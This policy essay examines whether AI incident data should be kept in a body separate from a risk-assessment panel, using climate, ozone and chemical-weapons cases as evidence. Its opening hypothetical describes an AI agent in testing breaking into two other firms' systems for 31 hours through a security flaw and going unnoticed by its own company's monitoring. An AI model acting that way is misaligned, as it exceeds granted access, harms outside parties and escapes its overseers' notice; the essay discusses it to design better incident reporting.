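The company has three days to report the incident to the data body. It fills in a standard form with the dates, the type of model, what the agent did, whose systems it entered and who noticed. The form also needs an open field, because new abilities can appear after a model's release and cause unexpected types of incident, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out. The company can ask the data body to keep some details confidential, such as the security flaw the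 agent used. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted legal protection for those who disclose a risk before anyone has a fix for it. Without that protection, the company may have good reason not to disclose the risk.

The data body gives the incident a number, say 118, compares the company's account with reports from the two victims, and asks for the agent's logs. Nine news articles appear in the meantime, and staff file them all under 118. They count everything that follows from one test run as one incident and record the number of victims in a separate field. This avoids the problem with the OECD monitor, where coverage of the Hugging Face breach is spread over several entries.

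The company then gets five days to correct factual errors, and the data body keeps a public list of the changes the company requests. The published record includes the 31 hours, the two victims and the fact that one of them noticed first. It also shows which details the victims confirmed and which come only from the company. It doesn't use words like "rogue" or "near miss".

At the end of June, the data body publishes its quarterly figures. One of them is the number of incidents for every million hours that agents spent in testing:

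incident rate = incidents ÷ agent-hours of testing × 1,000,000

From January to March, companies reported 3 incidents in 10 million hours, a rate of 0.30 per million hours. From April to June, they reported 6 incidents in 40 million hours, a rate of 0.15. The number of incidents doubled while the rate halved. The data body publishes both figures and adds that four companies reported for the first time. A company could quote the rate to argue that its industry is getting safer, and a campaigner could quote the count to argue that it is getting more dangerous.

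The panel decides what the figures mean. It might reason that the count matters more to potential victims, while the rate is better evidence about the agents and their safeguards. Its members read the six records and find that outsiders noticed the breach first in four cases. They compare this with published research on whether agents hide their actions. They conclude, with medium confidence, that companies' own monitoring often catches such breaches too late. Two members dissent because the four new companies make the quarters hard to compare. The panel cites record 118 and the other five so that readers can check the finding.

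The panel also asks how often safeguards stop an agent before it gets out, and the data body agrees to start collecting this figure in the next quarter.

If the company thinks the agent was inside the other firms for 20 hours rather than 31, it takes its logs to the data body. If it accepts the record but disputes the conclusion, it sends its evidence to the panel. When the company discovers a third victim in August, the data body publishes a corrected record, keeps the old version available and alerts the panel, which decides whether its finding still stands.

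### Rules for the join

The charters leave several ways for one body, or a government that backs it, to interfere with the other. Six rules would block the most obvious ones.

The data body would announce fixed release dates a year in advance, as national statistical offices do for unemployment figures. It would publish each incident record a set number of days after the incident was reported. This would prevent anyone from holding back bad figures until after a summit or a product launch.

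The panel needs more freedom to decide when to update a risk model. The workshop participants generally agreed that important new evidence should trigger updates, as well as the calendar. Examples include the release of a much more capable AI model or a new type of attack. Deciding whether an AI model is "much more capable" takes judgement, so the panel should make that decision.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the UN AI Panel's reports follow a political calendar that the panel does not control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by contrast, recommended timing the annual report to the Global Dialogue. Keeping the annual report tied to the Dialogue and letting the panel choose when to issue shorter assessments can meet both concerns.

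Governments, companies, journalists and the panel would see new figures at the same time. This would prevent a government from preparing a rebuttal before others have the figures, an investor from trading on them early, and the panel from shaping news coverage of them before outsiders could check them. The only exception would be the few days each company has to check its own record before release.

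Some details, such as an attack method that still works, are too dangerous to publish. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure for these, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. Everyone on the same tier should still receive the information at the same time.

**Published methods.** The data body would publish its definitions, formulas and computer code. It would announce any change to a definition in advance, and for a year after the change it would calculate the figure under both the old and new definitions. Otherwise it could lower the reported number of incidents by changing what counts as one. Stable methods also matter because, Fournier-Tombs argues, governments can't tell whether their policies work unless they can compare one year with the next.

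**Separate budgets and appointments.** Each body would have its own multi-year budget, and nobody could serve on both boards. Different authorities would appoint the two heads. This would prevent a government angry about a risk finding from punishing the panel by cutting a budget that also pays for the data, or from replacing the leaders of both bodies at once. The WMO and the IPCC do not fully meet this standard, since the WMO pays part of the IPCC's costs.

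Both bodies would also have to disclose who funds them, how much each donor gives and on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN AI Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give the amounts or conditions, though they do not claim that this shows undue influence. The data body should also refuse paid work from the companies whose records it checks. The workshop participants similarly warned against letting one organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it.

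Giving the panel **a right to request data** would prevent the data body, or the governments that oversee it, from avoiding measurements that might embarrass someone. Requests and refusals would be public, so outsiders could see which questions repeatedly went unanswered. The UN AI Panel would benefit from such a right now. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

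Any qualified group could use the data, including the restricted tier, on the same terms as the official panel. If governments pressed the panel to soften a finding, another group could publish its own assessment from the same records. The *International AI Safety Report* would be an obvious candidate for this role.

Rival assessments would be useful even without political pressure. Jackson and colleagues argue that when risk models with different assumptions give similar results, people can trust them more, and when the results differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter most. There is also a diplomatic argument for them. Pouget and colleagues warn the UN against relying on a single outside report about advanced AI, because states that feel excluded from it may reject the UN's conclusions as well. But assessors with a right of access would still need money for staff and security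 clearances, so most would probably come from rich countries.

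## The view that separation protects the data

Supporters of separation accept that no institutional design can stop a risk finding from angering a government or a company, so they try to limit the resulting damage. They argue that monitoring data are safer in a different institution from the one that assesses risk, for three reasons.

The first is that figures without a verdict threaten fewer interests. A data body that reports six incidents in a quarter, as in the invented case above, does not accuse anyone of carelessness or call any product unsafe. A company that dislikes the figure can still offer its own explanation. It has much less room to do so when a panel concludes that companies often catch breaches too late. The difference is one of degree, since a count can also hurt a company named in five of the incidents.

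Separate institutions let a government reject a risk assessment and still exchange data. If one institution did both jobs, a government that objected to the findings could either stay and dispute them or leave and take its records with it. With two institutions, it can leave the assessment panel, tell its voters it has done so, and keep exchanging data.

Finally, the rules sketched above would let rival assessors work from the same published record. Underfunding the panel or weakening its findings would then achieve less, because the evidence would stay public.

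AI has no data-collection body on which to test this argument, so the evidence must come from other fields. A large test came from climate science in 2026.

### The US withdrawal from the IPCC

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the memorandum published in the Federal Register, lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The list includes the UN climate convention and the IPCC, which is oddly placed among the non-UN bodies. It omits the two organisations that founded the IPCC, the UN Environment Programme and the WMO, so the order takes the US out of the assessment panel but not out of the WMO, which coordinates the world's weather data.

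The second step of the argument predicts this, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. The memorandum gives no separate reason for each body. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), all 66 operate against US interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. Neither document explains why the WMO was left off the list or says whether anyone considered withdrawing from it. The memorandum also states that Trump's review of further findings "remains ongoing", so the WMO could still appear on a later list.

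Some of the other bodies Trump left fit poorly with the first step. The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects yearly reports from governments on the tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons they import and export. It is close to a pure data body because it passes no judgement on what they report, but Trump still left it. He also left the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, for which publishing market statistics is a large part of the work. A data body that issues no verdicts can therefore still lose a member that sees little use in its data.

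The US exit from the IPCC had in practice begun a year earlier, in February 2025, when the administration kept its delegation away from a plenary, a meeting of all member governments, in Hangzhou, China. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), this was the first plenary the United States had missed since the IPCC's founding in 1988. It also missed the next one, in Lima.

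NASA also ended its contract for the technical support unit of Working Group III, which assesses ways to limit climate change. Such units do the organising and much of the technical work for hundreds of volunteer authors. This one had ten staff, nine of them American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. They kept their jobs but could do no IPCC work after 14 February. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that a NASA spokesperson attributed the contract's termination to guidance on cutting non-essential consulting contracts. NASA also abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Katherine Calvin, one of the working group's two co-chairs.

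US funding may matter most in the long run. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the United States gave the IPCC about $1.8 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as Germany, the second-largest donor. Over the IPCC's history, the United States has supplied around 30% of voluntary contributions, roughly $67 million by Carbon Brief's count. It paid nothing in 2025. The first Trump administration also stopped paying in 2017, and other countries gave more until US payments resumed.

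This time other contributors have not filled the gap. Contributions are running at 3.5 million Swiss francs a year. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, warned in October 2026 that this puts completion of the current reports at risk, and that the panel needs more than 5.8 million a year, deep spending cuts, or some of both. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse* reports that governments left that month's meeting without agreeing on a budget. Restoring the US contribution would close much of the gap but not all, because the withdrawal worsened deficits that go back to 2024, when the United States was still paying.

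The scientific work has continued. Soon after the Hangzhou meeting, a group of US universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC and asked researchers to nominate themselves, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). The alliance nominated 282 people. Harvey and Schonhardt report that 63 US scientists became authors, while Carbon Brief counts 55 with posts at US institutions. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* finds that the United States still supplies more authors than any other country. Calvin remains co-chair of her working group, although NASA no longer employs her. By March 2026 the IPCC had selected all its authors and held their first joint meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026).

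The alliance could not replace everyone. Its chair told Harvey and Schonhardt that the number of federal scientists willing to stand as candidates fell sharply because they felt they could not take on the role. Many of the Americans who best know the government's observations work for NOAA and NASA. Separate institutions do little to protect an assessment panel whose experts work for the same government as the people who run the instruments.

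The US government also lost some influence by withdrawing. Unless it returns, it will have no say when governments approve the new summaries line by line. A delegation that rejected the science could have held up those sessions for days, so its absence may make the panel's work easier. In a combined body, the same delegation might have stayed for the weather data and used its seat to obstruct the assessment.

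### Data tied to the treaty

Under the UN climate convention, by contrast, countries report their national greenhouse gas emissions to the same institution under which they negotiate cuts. When the US government turned away from climate policy, it also withheld its data. Carbon Brief notes that the United States failed to report its emissions in 2025, in breach of its obligations.

Outsiders can rebuild part of the missing record. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO told Carbon Brief that other groups could get close to the old official carbon dioxide figures from US energy statistics. A different agency, the Energy Information Administration, publishes those statistics, and energy companies rely on them. Andrew saw no guarantee that they would continue, but he thought the industry would be extremely unhappy to lose them. Emissions from farming and land use, and emissions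 of other gases, are far harder to estimate from outside.

So the United States' figures for the climate treaty stopped, while its figures for the energy business remained available to others. That fits the case for separation, but so does another explanation. National emissions figures show how much one country contributes to the problem, and a temperature reading does not. A government might well stop publishing the more embarrassing figures whichever institution received them.

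### The Arctic Report Card

On 11 August 2026, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, ended its support for the Arctic Report Card. This yearly, peer-reviewed assessment has described changes in Arctic temperatures, sea ice and tundra since 2006, with contributions from more than 100 scientists and Indigenous observers. NOAA's communications director said the agency would no longer coordinate the report but would continue to collect all the data it had contributed and keep them public. ABC News' *Federal government ends support for key Arctic climate report* (2026) notes that the agency gave no reason.

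This is unusually direct support for the idea that figures threaten fewer interests than conclusions do, because the same agency, under the same administration, dropped the interpretation and promised to keep the measurements. NOAA also said its Arctic observations support national security, weather prediction, safe navigation and the economies of coastal communities, so the data have users whom the administration wants to serve.

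Dropping the Arctic Report Card was easier than replacing it. According to KYUK's *NOAA is ending support for a key climate report* (2026), NOAA had supplied the coordinating editor, the website and the videos, while most of the authors were volunteers. Dozens of NOAA employees and contractors had also kept the work on schedule, mostly behind the scenes, according to the editors' account on the Arctic Report Card website (2026).

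Other organisations stepped in within a month. CIRES's *2026 Arctic Report Card finds critical support from strategic partners* (2026) announced on 9 September that the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, had agreed to provide infrastructure and distribution. The Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme will organise the scientific review, as it has in past years. The editors plan to publish in December, but they describe a substantial shortfall and say many needs for a full release remain unmet. Even if the release succeeds, Twila Moon, one of the three editors, considers the end of the US federal effort a real loss, according to Grist's *Trump administration pulls support for annual Arctic environmental report* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian article.

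The third step of the argument therefore held up fairly well, at least for a report with a 20-year reputation and editors outside the government. The editors work at the University of Alaska Fairbanks and the University of Colorado Boulder, so NOAA could end its support without dismissing them. They could also continue the report with data that anyone may use. A new AI panel would not have that reputation or, at first, a scientific society ready to rescue it.

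So far, the only evidence that the data are protected is NOAA's promise. US sea-ice figures continued to appear after August. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026) reports a minimum of 4.6 million square kilometres on 12 September, tied for the tenth-lowest since satellite records began. But those figures come from NASA and the National Snow and Ice Data Center, so they do not show whether NOAA is keeping its promise. The NASA article also states that natural variability alone cannot explain the long decline of the ice. A US government website was therefore still publishing an unwelcome conclusion alongside the data, which is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that conclusions bring punishment.

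NOAA also combined the two roles for the Report Card, making many of the observations and coordinating the assessment. It could still end the assessment and keep the observations, so the data did not need a separate institution to survive this decision.

### The gas that should have been disappearing

The best success story for this view concerns the ozone layer. CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required every country to stop producing it by 2010. Countries report their own production under the treaty, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006.

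Anyone with good measurements of the air can check those reports. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a rate scientists know fairly well, so they can work out how much people release:

emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that sunlight destroys 90,000 tonnes in a year but the total in the air falls by only 30,000 tonnes. People must then have released 60,000 tonnes. Some emissions are normal because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but they should shrink as the old stock runs down.

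Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had instead risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. The concentration of the gas had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. Montzka and colleagues said that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. Old products could not explain the rest, so they suspected new production that no country had reported.

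Finding the source took measurements closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Matthew Rigby and colleagues, 2019) combined frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of the winds to work out where polluted air had come from. CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The study could not locate the source of the rest because many parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

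In a second paper, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in a single year. This left them at about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to roughly their level before 2013. The Chinese authorities had stepped up factory inspections after the first paper appeared, and campaigners had published interviews with foam makers who admitted using the gas. The timing strongly suggests that exposure helped, though air measurements can't prove why factories stopped using it.

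The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel reviews the state of the ozone layer at least every four years. It did not discover the unexpected CFC-11 emissions, but its earlier projections showed how fast CFC-11 should be declining. In November 2018 the treaty's members asked it for a special report on the emissions and asked a second panel, on technology and economics, where the gas might be coming from. The science panel's final report, in 2021, brought together the global and regional measurements and estimated how the extra emissions would affect the ozone layer's recovery. Governments do not negotiate the wording of the panel's reports line by line, as they do with IPCC summaries. The panel gave them a common account of the problem, and no government could change the underlying records by disputing it.

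### Other explanations for the same cases

An objection to all this evidence is that something other than separation may have protected the data. One possible explanation is that weather data is valuable to every state. American airlines, farmers and armed forces need forecasts, which depend on foreign readings, so the United States had a strong reason to stay in the WMO whatever it thought of the IPCC. If that explanation is right, useful data would also survive in a combined body, and data of little daily use would be at risk even in a separate one. The arms register fits this explanation better than it fits the view that separation protects data.

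The CFC-11 record is a partial counterexample to the objection. Forecasters don't need to know how much CFC-11 is in the air, but researchers have been able to measure it for decades because a few governments paid for the stations, in part to see whether the treaty was working. A monitoring programme can therefore last without being useful to everyone, as long as some wealthy sponsors are willing to fund it for the long term. But this makes the record depend heavily on agencies such as NOAA and NASA, and a hostile US administration could cut their observations without withdrawing from any international body.

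The other possible explanation is the number of independent networks, and the CFC-11 case counts against separation as the main one. NOAA runs one global network for such gases. A second, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, has its own stations and calibration, and it recorded the same slowdown. The readings that pointed to China came from South Korea and Japan, so China could not have withheld them even if it had left the treaty.

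The people who measured the gases also helped judge what the measurements meant. Montzka's team worked at NOAA, which collected the data, and the team's first paper concluded that somebody was probably breaking the treaty. Rigby was a lead author of the chapter on these gases in the Scientific Assessment Panel's 2018 report. NOAA and NASA also sponsor the panel's assessments. A strict charter like the one sketched earlier for an AI data body would have barred NOAA from saying anything about unreported production. Another group would probably have reached the same conclusion from the public record, but perhaps a year or two later.

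Separation does seem to let an angry government quit the risk assessment without disrupting data collection, but separate membership within one institution may be enough. When the United States left UNESCO in the 1980s, it stayed in the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, which coordinates ocean observations. The commission is part of UNESCO, but a country can join it without being a member of UNESCO.

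Keeping the IPCC separate from the WMO shielded the readings but made the assessment easier to attack. The United States government could abandon the panel without upsetting anyone who needs a forecast. If leaving the IPCC had also meant leaving the WMO, American forecasters and airlines might have fought to keep the country in both.

The objection affects what to build first for AI. If independent measurement was the main protection for the ozone data, an AI data body that relied on companies' own reports would lack that protection, however carefully its charter separated it from the panel. Some AI data could come from outsiders, as the readings from Gosan and Hateruma did. Satellite images show large computing centres under construction, and anyone with an account can test a released model. But outsiders can measure how an unreleased model behaves in internal tests only if the company gives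 them access.

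## The view that separation only moves the dispute to the panel

Sceptics can accept that gas measurements and temperature readings survived the disputes described above and still think that separation achieves little. Governments and companies fight over the conclusions drawn from readings, and rarely over the readings themselves, because the conclusions affect who has to pay, stop an activity or explain themselves. If the data body may not draw those conclusions, the assessment panel must, and everyone with something to lose will press it.

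A company that disliked the panel's verdict could question the members' motives, lobby for friendlier members, or ask a government to cut the panel's budget. On this view, separation moves the pressure to the panel without reducing it.

### Scholars on science and politics

Sceptics can draw on decades of research into how science and politics mix. Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientists who advise American regulators, argued that these advisers cannot keep to pure science because the research they rely on leaves gaps that only judgement can fill. Advisers and officials still draw a line between science and policy, a practice sociologists call boundary work, because whatever falls on the scientific side gains authority. *States of Knowledge* (2004), which Jasanoff edited, develops the broader idea of co-production, which holds that people's ways of understanding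 the world and their ways of governing it shape each other.

Clark Miller applied this idea to climate in the same book. Climate once meant the usual weather of a place, which was a local concern. When scientists described it as a single global system, they helped make it a matter for global institutions. In an earlier article, *Hybrid Management* (2001), Miller argued that bodies working between science and international politics combine scientific and political elements, take them apart again, and keep renegotiating the line between them.

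In *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009), the geographer Mike Hulme traces much of the public argument about climate change to differences in values, fears and ideas about progress, which better science cannot remove. If he is right, people will bring those differences to any panel meant to settle the matter and will argue about them in scientific language.

Other researchers have observed these arguments directly. In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, De Pryck (2021) used ethnographic methods to study how governments and scientists produced the summary of the IPCC's 2014 Synthesis Report. She treats consensus as something participants make through procedures, images and choices of wording. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hannah Hughes describes approval sessions as a continuation of the UN climate negotiations, often with the same delegates. At the sessions for the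 last full assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. The summary on limiting climate change grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. Hughes thinks governments' control over the text is limited, however, because the authors can object to changes that do not fit the longer report.

Most of this research concerns the line between science and policy, which is closer to the Red Book's division between assessing and managing a risk than to the proposed division between collecting data and assessing it. Sceptics therefore have to extend the research to cover the proposal. That seems reasonable for the panel, which would do the same kind of work as the IPCC. But co-production would also apply to the data body, since someone must decide what to count, and this weakens the claim that all the pressure would end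 up at the panel.

### What governments cut from a summary in 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on limiting climate change. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the draft sentences and the objections to them. The approved wording is in the *Summary for Policymakers* by Edenhofer, Pichs-Madruga and colleagues. The table paraphrases five of the changes.

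| Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in any of the previous three decades | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end |
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
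| More than half of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | About half came in the last 40 years |
| Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth from 2000 to 2010 | Energy supply caused 47%, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3% |
| Four charts and related text comparing groups of countries, mostly by income | Deleted |

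The first four changes did little damage, and the fourth gave readers more detail. Anyone can check the third, because the approved summary still gives the totals a little further on. Adding its figures for fossil fuels, cement and land use gives 910 billion tonnes by 1970 and 1,980 billion by 2010:

share emitted since 1970 = (1,980 − 910) ÷ 1,980 ≈ 54%

Judged by the central estimates, the draft was therefore right. But the land-use total is uncertain by 300 billion tonnes, which is why China had questioned the high confidence attached to the claim. "About half" is a fair description.

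The fifth change concerned income groups. The authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four groups, from low to high income. UN climate negotiators used an older division, in which developed countries carried heavier duties. *The Politics of Approval* reports that developed countries wanted to reconsider that division on the basis of income, while some developing countries with fast-growing economies and emissions wanted to keep it. Negotiations on a new climate agreement were under way, and opponents of the income groups said openly that policymakers would use the summary in those negotiations.

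A smaller group of delegates and authors spent three days on the problem. The authors said that researchers commonly use income and that it explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. The opponents replied that income leaves out history and national circumstances. Third World Resurgence quotes Saudi Arabia's more technical objection that comparisons between income groups can mislead when only some countries change groups.

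That objection had some substance. A country that grew richer by burning coal may be in the upper-middle group because of that growth, so the group's emissions will seem to have risen quickly partly because of how the authors chose its members. A footnote on method could have explained this, but the opponents thought that was not enough. The authors' last offer, to keep four similar groups and remove almost every mention of income, also failed.

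The delegates then deleted the four charts and their accompanying text. One country asked to keep at least the references to the chapters where readers could find the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those who refused, and the references were deleted too. Deleting the references seems hard to justify by a worry about statistical method.

The dispute was about which countries to compare, so the emissions data could not have settled it. A separate data body would have published every country's emissions and left the panel to choose the groups, and the delegates would have had the same argument. This is strong evidence for the sceptics' view, though it comes from a panel where governments approve every line.

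Removing governments from approval would not necessarily end the argument either. Hughes finds that 60% of the scientists who drafted the summaries for the last two full assessments came from 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and Britain. For many developing countries, approval is the best chance to challenge how scientists from richer countries have framed the problem. Without it, developing countries would have more reason to fight over who writes the report.

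### The timetable of the Seventh Assessment Report

Governments can also put pressure on a panel before it has found anything. Since January 2024, the IPCC's members have failed at six sessions in a row to agree when the three main parts of the Seventh Assessment Report should appear. Governments are due to review progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028, in the global stocktake. Reports published in 2029 would come too late to influence that review.

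Countries took sides on the schedule early. Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029* reports that in Istanbul in January 2024, India and other developing countries resisted a faster schedule that developed nations promoted. Members agreed only that the three parts would come out in 2028 or 2029. Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report* reports that in August 2024, European and Latin American states, small islands and the least developed countries wanted delivery by mid-2028, but about a dozen developing countries, led by Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China, opposed it.

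Governments meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025 let the scientists start without a deadline, as Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* describes. In Lima that October, they considered a compromise with a longer schedule, but neither side changed its position, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reports that even routine matters had become controversial.

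The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2026) points out that each session matters more as the cycle goes on, because the authors need basic decisions to produce the reports. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, members made no decision on the timetable. According to IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline*, the friction spread to other business, including a review of the IPCC's rules. Members postponed that review to later sessions.

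The IPCC's sixth attempt to agree on a timetable for its reports was in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) names eight countries that wanted the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change in 2029: Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. The meeting ran over time, some small delegations had to go home, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended it without an agreement. The IPCC can keep working in the meantime, according to cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, and its next session is in Singapore in March 2027.

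Both camps say they are defending science. The eight countries argued that a compressed schedule would overload reviewers and that the IPCC should protect its scientific independence. *IPCC's AR7 timeline impasse persists over 'science' versus 'politics' divide* (Bomzan, 2026) traces the deadlock to the link with the stocktake. On the other side, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries warned against cutting climate policy off from the evidence and blamed "entrenched interests" (ETV Bharat, *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports*, 2026).

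Not all supporters of a slower schedule are oil producers. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very fast process would not be inclusive. Countries that agree with her point out that scientists with few resources struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid IPCC work. But the least developed countries, whose scientists probably have the fewest resources, complained in October about the delay. Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date and avoiding overlapping reviews so that poorer countries could cope. This would address much of the concern about inclusion and still meet the deadline for the stocktake.

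A government that cannot change a finding can try to delay it until it is too late to matter. The UN AI Panel is less exposed to this tactic because the General Assembly requires it to report every year. The fixed political calendar that Tucker and colleagues criticise at least prevents governments from arguing about the date of each report.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria worked under a division similar to the one proposed for AI, though their evidence concerned war crimes. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, set up a fact-finding mission that could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate body, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to name those responsible. The comparison with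 AI is imperfect because a finding that someone used a weapon is already more than a measurement.

On 4 April 2017, an attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people. The fact-finding mission reported in June that the victims had been exposed to the nerve agent sarin or a similar substance. On 24 October, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint body's mandate. Two days later, the joint body held the Syrian government responsible for the attack. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November. The joint body closed, while the fact-finding mission continued.

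The body that established facts outlasted the one that named culprits, but separation may not be the only reason, because the two also depended on different authorities. The joint body needed the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, to renew its mandate. The fact-finding mission worked under the OPCW, where no country has a veto. Russia might well have ended the mission too if it had had the power. For AI, this suggests that who can close each body matters, as well as what each body may say.

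The mission's troubles grew after an attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Russia and Syria claimed that opponents of the government had staged the scene. Leaked documents showed that an OPCW engineer thought two gas cylinders found there had more likely been placed by hand than fallen from the air. The OPCW stood by the report, and an inquiry in 2020 found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality.

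The argument about the cylinders was technical, but settling it would do much to identify the attacker, because only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft over Douma. The mission was not allowed to name anyone, but its findings came so close to identifying the attacker that it drew the same kind of criticism as the joint body. Russia had already criticised the mission's methods over Khan Shaykhun, while the joint body still existed, so the joint body's closure cannot fully explain the criticism. Still, Douma suggests that the dispute can move to the data body if a hostile government gets rid of the panel or if the facts alone point clearly to a culprit, a risk that the sceptics' argument overlooks.

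### Who may influence the UN AI Panel

Governments disagreed about the UN AI Panel's independence before it had any members. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Global North countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

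Both positions had drawbacks. A channel for guidance could also carry pressure, but without one, governments have less reason to accept findings they dislike. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments do not usually question an approved IPCC summary once they meet in the UN climate negotiations. They accept it because they have already approved it line by line, over long nights. No government has approved any of the UN AI Panel's July report, so any government can disown it.

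The AI panel's founding resolution left much of the conflict unresolved. The IPCC's member governments decide its rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on comparable principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague text. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules, which puts a lot of pressure on a group of at most five people. There was broad agreement on shielding the panel from large technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

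Tucker and colleagues then criticised the July report as sceptics would expect, arguing that it does not establish the panel's independence from industry or states. The report does not explain how members reach conclusions when they disagree, and it is unclear whether governments can filter what the panel publishes. Members must declare their interests, but the declarations are not public. The report also gives more space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks than to harm from existing systems. This emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, and readers cannot tell whether the panel ranked the risks carefully or followed those interests.

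Their strongest point is that the panel relies on developers' evidence despite its own warnings, and never explains how it corrects for this. A separate data body could help by recording who produced each result, how they produced it, and whether anyone else has confirmed it. But it would also have to tell companies when their evidence was weak, so some of the dispute would move from the panel to the data body.

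The critics want the panel to publish its methods, records of its discussions, and competing views where members disagree. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The secretariat is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also does policy work. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to place it there. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not opposed to the whole idea.

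The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach partly met one of these demands by separating findings from extrapolation, but its main figures still match those from the review that OpenAI arranged.

### If the record survives

Defenders of separation can accept most of this criticism. They answer that confining the dispute to the panel is still an improvement, as long as the monitoring record is preserved. A later panel, a rival group or a court can then re-examine the evidence, which would be impossible if it had been destroyed during the dispute.

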